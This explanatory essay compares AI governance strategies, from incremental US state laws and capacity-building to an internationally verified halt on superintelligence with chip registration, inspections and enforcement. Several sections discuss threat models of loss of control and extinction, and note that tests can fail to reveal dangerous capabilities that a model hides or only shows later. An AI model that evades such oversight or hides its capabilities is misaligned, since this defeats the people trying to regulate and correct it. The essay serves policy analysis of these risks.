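Few supporters of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would claim that these laws can keep AI development safe permanently. They value the laws mainly for what may follow. To license or stop a dangerous model, a government needs staff who understand the technology, reliable information from the companies and the legal power to act. It can begin to acquire these through modest requirements that a legislature is willing to pass. If the realistic alternative to a weak law is no law, a government that refuses to start small will still lack all three when the danger becomes clear.

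### Building capacity before anyone is certain

The fullest recent version of this argument comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that also advises lawmakers. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now, while quickly building the capacity to regulate well if that proves necessary. Their argument rests on four assumptions, which appear in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), a short announcement of the essay:

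1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
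4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the systems exist.

A preview version by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published list omits it, so a reader who expects the risks to outweigh the benefits can still accept the argument.

The argument depends most on the fourth assumption. Suppose a regulator needs four years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers, and that unmistakable signs of danger appear one year before the first system that could cause a catastrophe. A government that waits for those signs will not be ready until three years after that system arrives. To be ready in time, it has to start three years before the signs appear, while reasonable people still disagree about whether there is a problem.

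These numbers are invented, but the American record suggests that the delays are long. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. The governor vetoed it, and the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States will come in 2028, in Illinois. Political opposition caused much of that delay, rather than the work of setting up an audit system, but a government that starts late should expect opposition too.

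Winter and Bullock think regulators are bad at predicting technology, so they do not conclude that governments should impose strict rules at once. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. Bad rules are also hard to remove. They therefore oppose a licensing system that would allow only AI already proven safe. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the long-term risk while research continued in authoritarian states.

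The strategy is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. The published essay, which Clark (2026) quotes at length in *Import AI 456*, recommends "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". In a pre-publication copy, Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth funding, because it would have a 5 per cent chance of affecting what may be the most important invention in history. They want to avoid slowing innovation.

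### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock start with transparency duties, which let outside researchers study what companies publish, and confidential reports, which can include details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to make public. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring confidential reports. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so the capacity to collect such information can disappear as well as grow.

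Winter and Bullock want auditors to judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it, which is more than Illinois will require. They also want a federal law to protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model without warning could have done great harm, but it would probably have been legal. A law that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not protect an employee who tried to warn the government about such a release.

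Flexible definitions are meant to keep a law from going out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill. But unelected officials would then decide whom the law covers, so Winter and Bullock want Congress and the White House to supervise them closely.

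Governments would also need to test models themselves. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, in law and give it more money. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has roughly ten times the funding. Winter and Bullock also suggest faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

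The last main measure is protecting model weights from theft. A company that discovers an unreleased model is dangerous can delay its release, but the delay does little good if a foreign government has already copied the weights. Winter and Bullock propose detailed federal security standards that would generally be voluntary but could be a condition of government grants and contracts.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all the recommendations but doubts that light-touch powers will stay that way. In his experience, a sufficiently motivated government can use an authority much more forcefully than its drafters intended. Winter and Bullock share some of this concern, so they do not propose wider emergency powers.

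### Readiness is not sufficiency

Winter and Bullock argue that the measures they propose under radical optionality would leave governments better able to respond to whatever happens. They do not argue that these measures would keep AI safe by themselves, and they accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Bullock (2026) also grants that people who favour strict rules may find the strategy insufficient, though he thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo.

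A rough model shows how far readiness goes. If safety depends on governments acting, the chance of success is the product of three probabilities:

P(ready) × P(acts in time, if ready) × P(action is enough, if taken in time)

If each is one half, the chance of success is 12.5 per cent. Raising readiness to 90 per cent would increase this to 22.5 per cent, a large gain for a cheap policy. But even perfect readiness would raise it only to 25 per cent unless another term also improved. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out the possibility that AI turns out to be safe without government action.

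Better information would probably help governments be ready and act in time. It would do much less for the last term, which depends on whether a government's actions can stop determined individuals and bind rival states. Winter and Bullock also leave open when a government should use its new powers. A regulator could have excellent staff and complete reports and still wait too long because a powerful company insists that the evidence is unclear.

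### Deciding in advance when to act

An earlier proposal tries to settle in advance when rules should tighten. Twenty-five researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, circulated it in October 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The paper calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, so that strict requirements would begin without a new political fight if progress is fast and relax if it slows.

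This could make it easier for people with different expectations to agree. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept a rule they don't expect to apply until then. Safety cases have a similar advantage, because a developer can easily show that a system is safe if it can't do very much.

Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, halt it when worrying capabilities appear, limit AI's autonomy in key social roles, and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Like Winter and Bullock, they want governments to build these capacities immediately. But they want developers of frontier systems to carry the burden of proof, whereas Winter and Bullock would leave most development unrestricted until a need for regulation becomes clear.

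They wrote that existing governance plans "fall critically short" because many were voluntary, covered only some countries, and excluded military AI and systems still in development. Some of this has changed now that the EU and three American states have binding rules. But whether the state laws apply depends on computing power and revenue rather than on what a model can do, so they don't automatically tighten as models become more capable.

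Bengio and colleagues also want outside auditors to have on-site access to a model's internal workings, and permission to modify the model in tests, from the start of development. The yearly audit in Illinois will be much narrower.

Automatic triggers are also fallible because they rely on tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model may do better in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore recommend large safety margins. A trigger set at the first proof of danger could take effect too late, but one set well below that point would restrict many harmless systems, and companies would press legislators to raise it.

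### From national licences to a global system

Even a perfectly prepared government has authority only over its own territory. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to extend national rules to other countries through trade. They would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries rather than companies. The system would work in six steps:

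1. Leading countries set up their own regulators. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a national authority would license AI companies, large data centres and each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the threshold in SB 53.
2. The IAIO works with these regulators to agree on minimum standards, and revises them as the technology changes.
3. The IAIO examines each country. It asks whether the country has put the standards into law and whether its regulator can enforce them. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies.
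4. Participating countries refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified country.
5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After some time, the IAIO makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that keeps trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate.

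Suppose a country refuses to regulate, one of its companies trains a powerful model, and a carmaker abroad uses that model to design its engines. Under the import rule, the carmaker could not sell those cars in any participating country, so it would have a strong reason to buy its AI elsewhere. The AI company would lose customers, and its government would find it harder to buy chips. If enough large markets took part, the company and its government would probably gain more from joining than from staying out.

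The sixth step addresses a familiar problem with international agreements, which is that punishing a violator is a burden each country would rather leave to others. Under this step, enforcement would already be part of every member's domestic law, so countries would have to organise themselves to avoid it.

The model for this system is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, checks how well countries supervise their airlines. It cannot ground airlines itself, but the US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the UN agency's standards. The EU and China have related policies. Trager and colleagues report that the yearly number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for part of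 this improvement.

Their other main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules. The share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This shows that such pressure can change laws around the world, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge it is hard to tell how much money laundering the rules prevent.

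AI would probably be harder to govern this way than aviation. Software crosses borders more easily than aircraft, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The great powers all benefit from safe aviation, but some of them might use AI inspections to learn a rival's secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce this risk by leaving inspections of companies to national regulators, but some good standards may depend on secrets that a country will not share. The agreement could also collapse if a few large markets left.

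The largest gap is military AI. The proposal covers only civilian systems, on the grounds that these are more urgent and easier to govern, and that success with them could help bring about military agreements. But a state that expects a decisive military advantage from AI can build it in a government laboratory, outside the certification system, and may consider trade penalties minor compared with that advantage. Certification could therefore narrow Bostrom's global governance gap for commercial AI while leaving his "safe first strike" problem largely unsolved.

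Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that leading countries would probably introduce licensing, or a close substitute, in the coming years. As long as they have not, the IAIO could begin by certifying something weaker, such as compulsory audits, because the trade mechanism works with any agreed minimum. It would then improve safety only as much as that minimum does.

### Have small steps led to larger ones?

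American states offer the best evidence so far that small steps can build up. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and, from 2026, to undergo yearly audits. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, California passed the much lighter SB 53 in 2025. New York then added a standing office and a shorter deadline for incident reports, and Illinois added compulsory audits.

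The laws have become stronger since SB 53. They now include one of SB 1047's main requirements, two years late and in a different state, but still lack its shutdown requirement. Incrementalists can fairly reply that SB 1047 never took effect, while SB 53 did and gave other states a model to follow.

New York's original law was stronger than California's, but the state weakened it with an amendment in March 2026, partly because of California's law. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline, though, and Illinois later adopted the same one.

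Utah's first step would have been HB 286, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told state senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, has since defeated a sitting senator in a primary election and plans to reintroduce it.

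Colorado weakened its AI rules in May 2026, when its governor signed a replacement for a 2024 law that mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

### The federal attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could end the sequence in every state at once. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission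 invited comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace some state AI laws. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is an act of Congress, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president and the commission have no authority to pre-empt state law.

Congress has been moving towards a compromise. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years. It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

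In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the areas where New York and Illinois went further than California.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum instead. States could keep or pass stronger laws, but the federal minimum would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that she had not released the full text. The technology industry still wants a single national standard, because companies find it costly to follow different rules in different states.

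The November elections improved the prospects for stronger rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk. Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a strong federal law would probably still need Trump's agreement.

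Winter and Bullock oppose early and broad pre-emption, although they think the federal government should eventually have the main responsibility for frontier AI. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so a ban on state regulation would be hard to reverse and might have no federal replacement for years. They want Congress to decide on a federal rule first, then override only the state laws that conflict with it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, Fiefia objected even to a three-year pause, calling it "a lifetime in AI".

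### Delay in Europe and voluntary promises in Washington

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, the National Law Review reported. The start dates moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for some of these duties and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The delay does not affect the separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. But it shows that a legislature can pass a strict requirement and then postpone it shortly before companies have to comply, and the Illinois audits could be postponed in the same way.

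The voluntary White House Accord is harder to classify, because Congress might later require the outside auditors that the companies have promised. Until then, Winter and Bullock's general point about industry agreements applies. If every company urgently needs to follow a standard, such an agreement gives nobody the legal authority to force those that refuse.

State legislatures took most of the steps toward stronger laws, while governors and the federal executive put up most of the resistance. Two years of lawmaking, mostly in one country, is a small sample. It supports the claim that a weak law can lead to a stronger one where legislators keep pressing and no higher authority stops them, but it does not show that this process will reach licensing or a global agreement by itself.

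### Do weak laws get in the way?

Some critics think weak laws are actively harmful rather than just a slow start. Legislators have limited time and political capital, and after passing one AI law they may feel they have dealt with the problem. The public may also assume that someone is checking the models. Newsom used a version of this argument against SB 1047, warning that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. He was objecting to a stronger law than the one he later signed, so people who want less regulation can use the argument as well as those who want more.

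Winter and Bullock's own premises lend the objection some support. One of their reasons for avoiding strict rules is that early rules tend to last longer than expected, but light rules can last too. Once companies have built their procedures around a weak standard, they have a reason to defend it, and New York's amendment shows how the first law can become the benchmark for later ones.

The forum discussion *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* considers whether the two laws are mainly symbolic, slightly useful in themselves or groundwork for something better. One respondent favours the last view, arguing that the laws establish large training runs as something governments regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason. The benefit would come later, if auditors learn to judge whether a model is dangerous or deceptive and lawmakers use their findings to write stricter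 rules.

There has been little evidence since 2025 that a weak law exhausts political will. California passed SB 53 and a year later created its voluntary verification scheme. Illinois could have just copied the California and New York laws, but it added audits. False reassurance is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the stronger law that people might have demanded if they had felt less safe. Reports and audits can also reduce false reassurance by revealing failures, if someone outside the company reads them and can check them.

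A weak law does the most damage when it prevents stronger ones. SB 53 left New York and Illinois free to pass stronger laws, and a federal minimum would also leave states free to do so. The original FRONTIER Act would have turned a light national standard into a limit on what states could require of developers, including new audits of whether a company's safety plan was good enough.

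## The case that only an international halt is enough

The incremental approach lets companies keep building more capable systems while governments learn to supervise them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has moved from technical safety research towards policy since 2023, think supervision cannot make this safe. In their view, nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals compatible with human survival. They want governments to stop anyone from building one until somebody does know, even if that takes decades.

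### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. At some point they use this "off switch" to impose a moratorium.
- **US National Project.** The US government takes charge of development, races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else.
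- **Light-Touch.** Private companies stay in charge, while the government helps them with security and regulates them lightly.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** The United States and China each threaten to sabotage any project of the other's that gets too far ahead, which keeps AI capabilities low.

They rate each scenario for four dangers. The last, lock-in, means the world gets stuck with harmful values or a lasting dictatorship.

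| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, two researchers who favour a halt, and are not based on a model or data. Even so, they rate the lock-in risk as the same for a halt as for the light-touch path, so the halt's advantage has to come from the other three dangers. They also list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, because a halt gains time but does not make superintelligence safe.

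The light-touch scenario includes most of what governments now require. Barnett and Scher discuss compulsory safety frameworks, inspections and audits as ways to improve it, but companies would still decide what to build under all of these. Barnett and Scher expect competition to leave companies too little time to deal with unforeseen problems as AI passes human level. They also doubt that companies can protect their model weights from foreign governments in time, and a stolen model would bring another competitor into the race.

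Advocates of an international halt also worry about misuse. Some companies will probably publish the weights of very capable models, and terrorists could use these to make biological weapons, which are much easier to build than to defend against. Finally, they think governments will not leave AI to private companies once it affects the balance of military power, so the light-touch arrangement will not last.

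That last point is a weak objection to incrementalism, because Winter and Bullock also assume that government oversight is inevitable, and their strategy is a plan for reaching it. The two sides disagree about whether a gradual transition can end well.

Barnett and Scher consider three ways AI development might continue safely without an international halt. The United States could gain such a large lead that it could impose rules on everyone else. Defensive technology could stay ahead of every new weapon. Or the United States and China could agree to develop AI slowly while monitoring each other. AI keeps improving in all three scenarios, so they all depend on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) being fairly easy. The third is closest to what incrementalists hope for. But Barnett and Scher argue that an agreement banning only misaligned systems would be unenforceable,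 because no current method can reliably tell them from aligned ones.

### The argument as premises and conclusion

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this position into a draft treaty. The reasoning in the two papers comes to roughly this:

1. If nobody stops them, developers will probably build superintelligence within years or decades.
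2. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would carry an unacceptable risk of human extinction.
3. Nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do, and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A regulator therefore cannot reliably approve the safe projects and stop the others.
4. Defensive technology will not reliably contain the damage.
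5. A superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so a halt has to cover every country.
6. A worldwide halt is achievable, and its own risks are smaller than those of continuing.

**Conclusion:** governments should halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until they have good reason to think it can continue safely.

On the second premise, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome. Most experts seem less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, only 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. But the argument does not depend on MIRI's estimate. Scher and colleagues say a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough, because societies already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism of the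 power-seeking argument might put the risk far below 10 per cent.

An incrementalist can accept the first and fifth premises and stay undecided about the second, but has to reject the third. Winter and Bullock's strategy works only if evidence of danger appears before the dangerous system does and regulators can interpret it. Bengio and colleagues would rely on licences and large safety margins to make up for the limits of testing.

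The third premise also matters for licensing. Aguirre's scheme requires a guarantee of bounded risk for the most capable systems it permits. If nobody can honestly give one, an authority that applied the rule strictly would refuse every application, and licensing would amount to a national halt. Scher and colleagues do not trust licensing to work this way, since regulators know no more than anyone else about how to align advanced AI. In practice, strict licensing would work as a halt only if officials kept refusing, year after year, while companies and rival countries pressed them to approve something.

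Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting to pause AI development. Once a model that could cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. AI chips will also have spread further by then, and states that have grasped the military value of AI may have built secret data centres. If they are right, waiting could remove the option of pausing later, which incrementalists want to keep open.

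Barnett and Scher accept that there is too little support for a halt today, so they mainly ask governments to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Winter and Bullock might agree with the principle, but a switch that works worldwide needs foreign inspections and control over chips, which go well beyond the capacity they want to build.

### How the draft agreement would work

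The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system from day to day. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Prior report, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
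| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ in further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

The ban would begin at one hundredth of SB 53's threshold and one thousandth of Aguirre's cap. It would have outlawed DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same amount. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as training for medical technology or self-driving cars.

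By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Many of these have public weights, so the agreement could not stop people from using them. The separate limit on further training is meant to prevent anyone from making them much more capable.

**Registering chips.** Governments can't reliably enforce limits on training unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

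The cluster size is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unregistered owner could not easily break the ban. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours.

Authorities would start with the largest sites, monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters could take until the second year, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline. Satellite images and electricity use make large data centres easy to find, but Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to locate. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

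Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. This looks feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

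**Checking how people use chips.** Companies could keep running existing models in monitored facilities. Inspectors would watch the sites, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could block training while still letting companies run models. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

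The agreement would ban or control research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Under the draft agreement, member countries would help catch violations by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They could also request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But every inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, and the draft forbids countries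 to interfere with these or hide violations from them.

If a country or company pursued superintelligence, members of the agreement would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its registered chips.

### Would it be sufficient if governments adopted it today?

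Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They caution that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim and both caveats in the conference version, published in July.

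Nobody has tested such a system, so the claim rests on informed judgement about its design. Some of the tools are immature. The draft relies on on-site inspectors because secure monitoring built into the chips could take another two to five years to develop. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless uses of AI are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones.

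The first caveat has probably begun to matter. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. That assumption is much less safe for today's more autonomous models, so a halt adopted now might need the closer monitoring of use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They say it is unclear how hard such monitoring would be.

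Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer a way to look for the weak points. An agreement has to stop people from acquiring chips without supervision, detect chips already outside the system, and keep supervised chips from leaving it. For each policy, they ask at what amount of computation it would stop working, the policy's "enforcement breaking point". Detection would probably fail first under the draft, because the methods that work for large data centres do not work for a few dozen chips in an office.

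*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept enough monitoring to make a moratorium verifiable, and compares such plans to the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control. MIRI is more hopeful about China. Its memo, updated in October 2026, collects official Chinese statements since 2017 that show willingness to engage in global AI governance. But being willing to talk is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, or Chinese inspectors into American ones.

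### A staged path

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible route in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
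3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world develops superintelligence safely.

This makes the position partly incremental. The first two stages consist of transparency, reporting and preparation, much like the measures in the previous section, and an incrementalist could support them without accepting the rest. But MIRI's researchers know where they want the stages to lead, and would regard stopping after the second as a failure.

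Scher and colleagues' own argument about time also counts against the staged path. START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks that long, starting now, would end in about 2035, but forecasters they cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research. The plan needs much faster diplomacy than START, perhaps after an accident that frightens both governments.

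### An earlier plan with one exempt laboratory

The proposal for a worldwide limit at 10²⁴ operations is older than the draft. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which Miotti and Akash Wasil first circulated in 2023 ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, combines the limit with a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. This secure international laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop AI above the cap. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies, and regulators would hold drills to see how quickly they could stop a training run or withdraw a model.

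Below the cap, developers of the larger systems would have to show that their models were safe before building them. Miotti argues that companies' voluntary scaling policies get this backwards, because they let development continue until a test shows that a model is already dangerous. He also objects that some of these policies allow a company to break its own rules if it thinks a competitor is being reckless.

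MAGIC would study advanced AI from the start, whereas Scher and colleagues would halt development first and mention a similar project as one possible condition for ending the halt. A single laboratory would avoid a race between companies, but its member countries would have to trust one another with the world's most powerful AI.

### Objections to a halt

**It would give up too much.** Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI capabilities, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and investors would suffer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also concedes that such agreements would sacrifice economic benefits in the short term. Supporters reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that the lost benefits are small compared with a serious chance of extinction. This will persuade only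 people who already believe the chance of extinction is serious. For someone who puts it at one in 10,000, decades without better general-purpose AI could easily be the greater loss.

Others fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues agree there is some risk of this, but they think an aligned superintelligence built under present conditions would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control it.

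**Some countries would refuse to join.** The draft offers members supervised access to AI chips and denies non-members the chips and the machines to make them. Scher and colleagues expect these incentives, and pressure from the two superpowers, to bring in nearly every country. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like earlier ones in which former enemies united against an urgent common threat.

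Nuclear history is a mixed precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those four failures, but if the fifth premise is right, it might not survive one such failure with superintelligence. The coalition would therefore have to be more willing to use force than nuclear powers usually have been, including against countries that could retaliate.

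Members could also cheat quickly, because they would keep their chips. At the speeds assumed in the draft, a country that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to rely on close monitoring and a quick response instead, to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

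Scher and colleagues think governments have to restrict AI research, though they agree that policing research is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, so without limits on research, ordinary computers might eventually be enough to build dangerous AI. A MIRI post from December 2025 suggests the rate could be as high as 60-fold for developers catching up with the frontier. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents American laws that restrict publication of nuclear research and allow the government to keep patents secret.

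They also argue that only a small group needs close attention. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice. The ban's scope in practice is also unclear. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) models its study of verification on their draft, but leaves open which research governments should restrict.

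**It is unclear what would end the halt.** The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place, but they leave the details open. Barnett and Scher also leave them open. They say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that governments can always end a long halt early.

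Some people hope AI systems could do the alignment research themselves and make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment, and stronger ones may not be trustworthy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a rival proposal, would slow development under verification rather than stop it.

A long halt also has to survive changes of government, economic crises and wars. If it had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 30 years would be 0.97³⁰, or about 40 per cent. Arms control offers little reassurance, since Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, before the treaty was due to expire.

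*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a pause between two rival powers could become less stable over time. Computing power keeps growing in the model, so each month a country that cheats can reach the frontier frozen by the pause faster, and its rival has less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the paper's example, this condition holds until month 18.9. Verified safety research, matched on both sides, extends the period to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

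These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. But that mechanism would threaten any halt meant to run for decades. The draft's most direct protection against it is the Executive Council's power to limit chip production, which the Council could use only if the United States and China both agreed.

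## The case for a verified slowdown with open research

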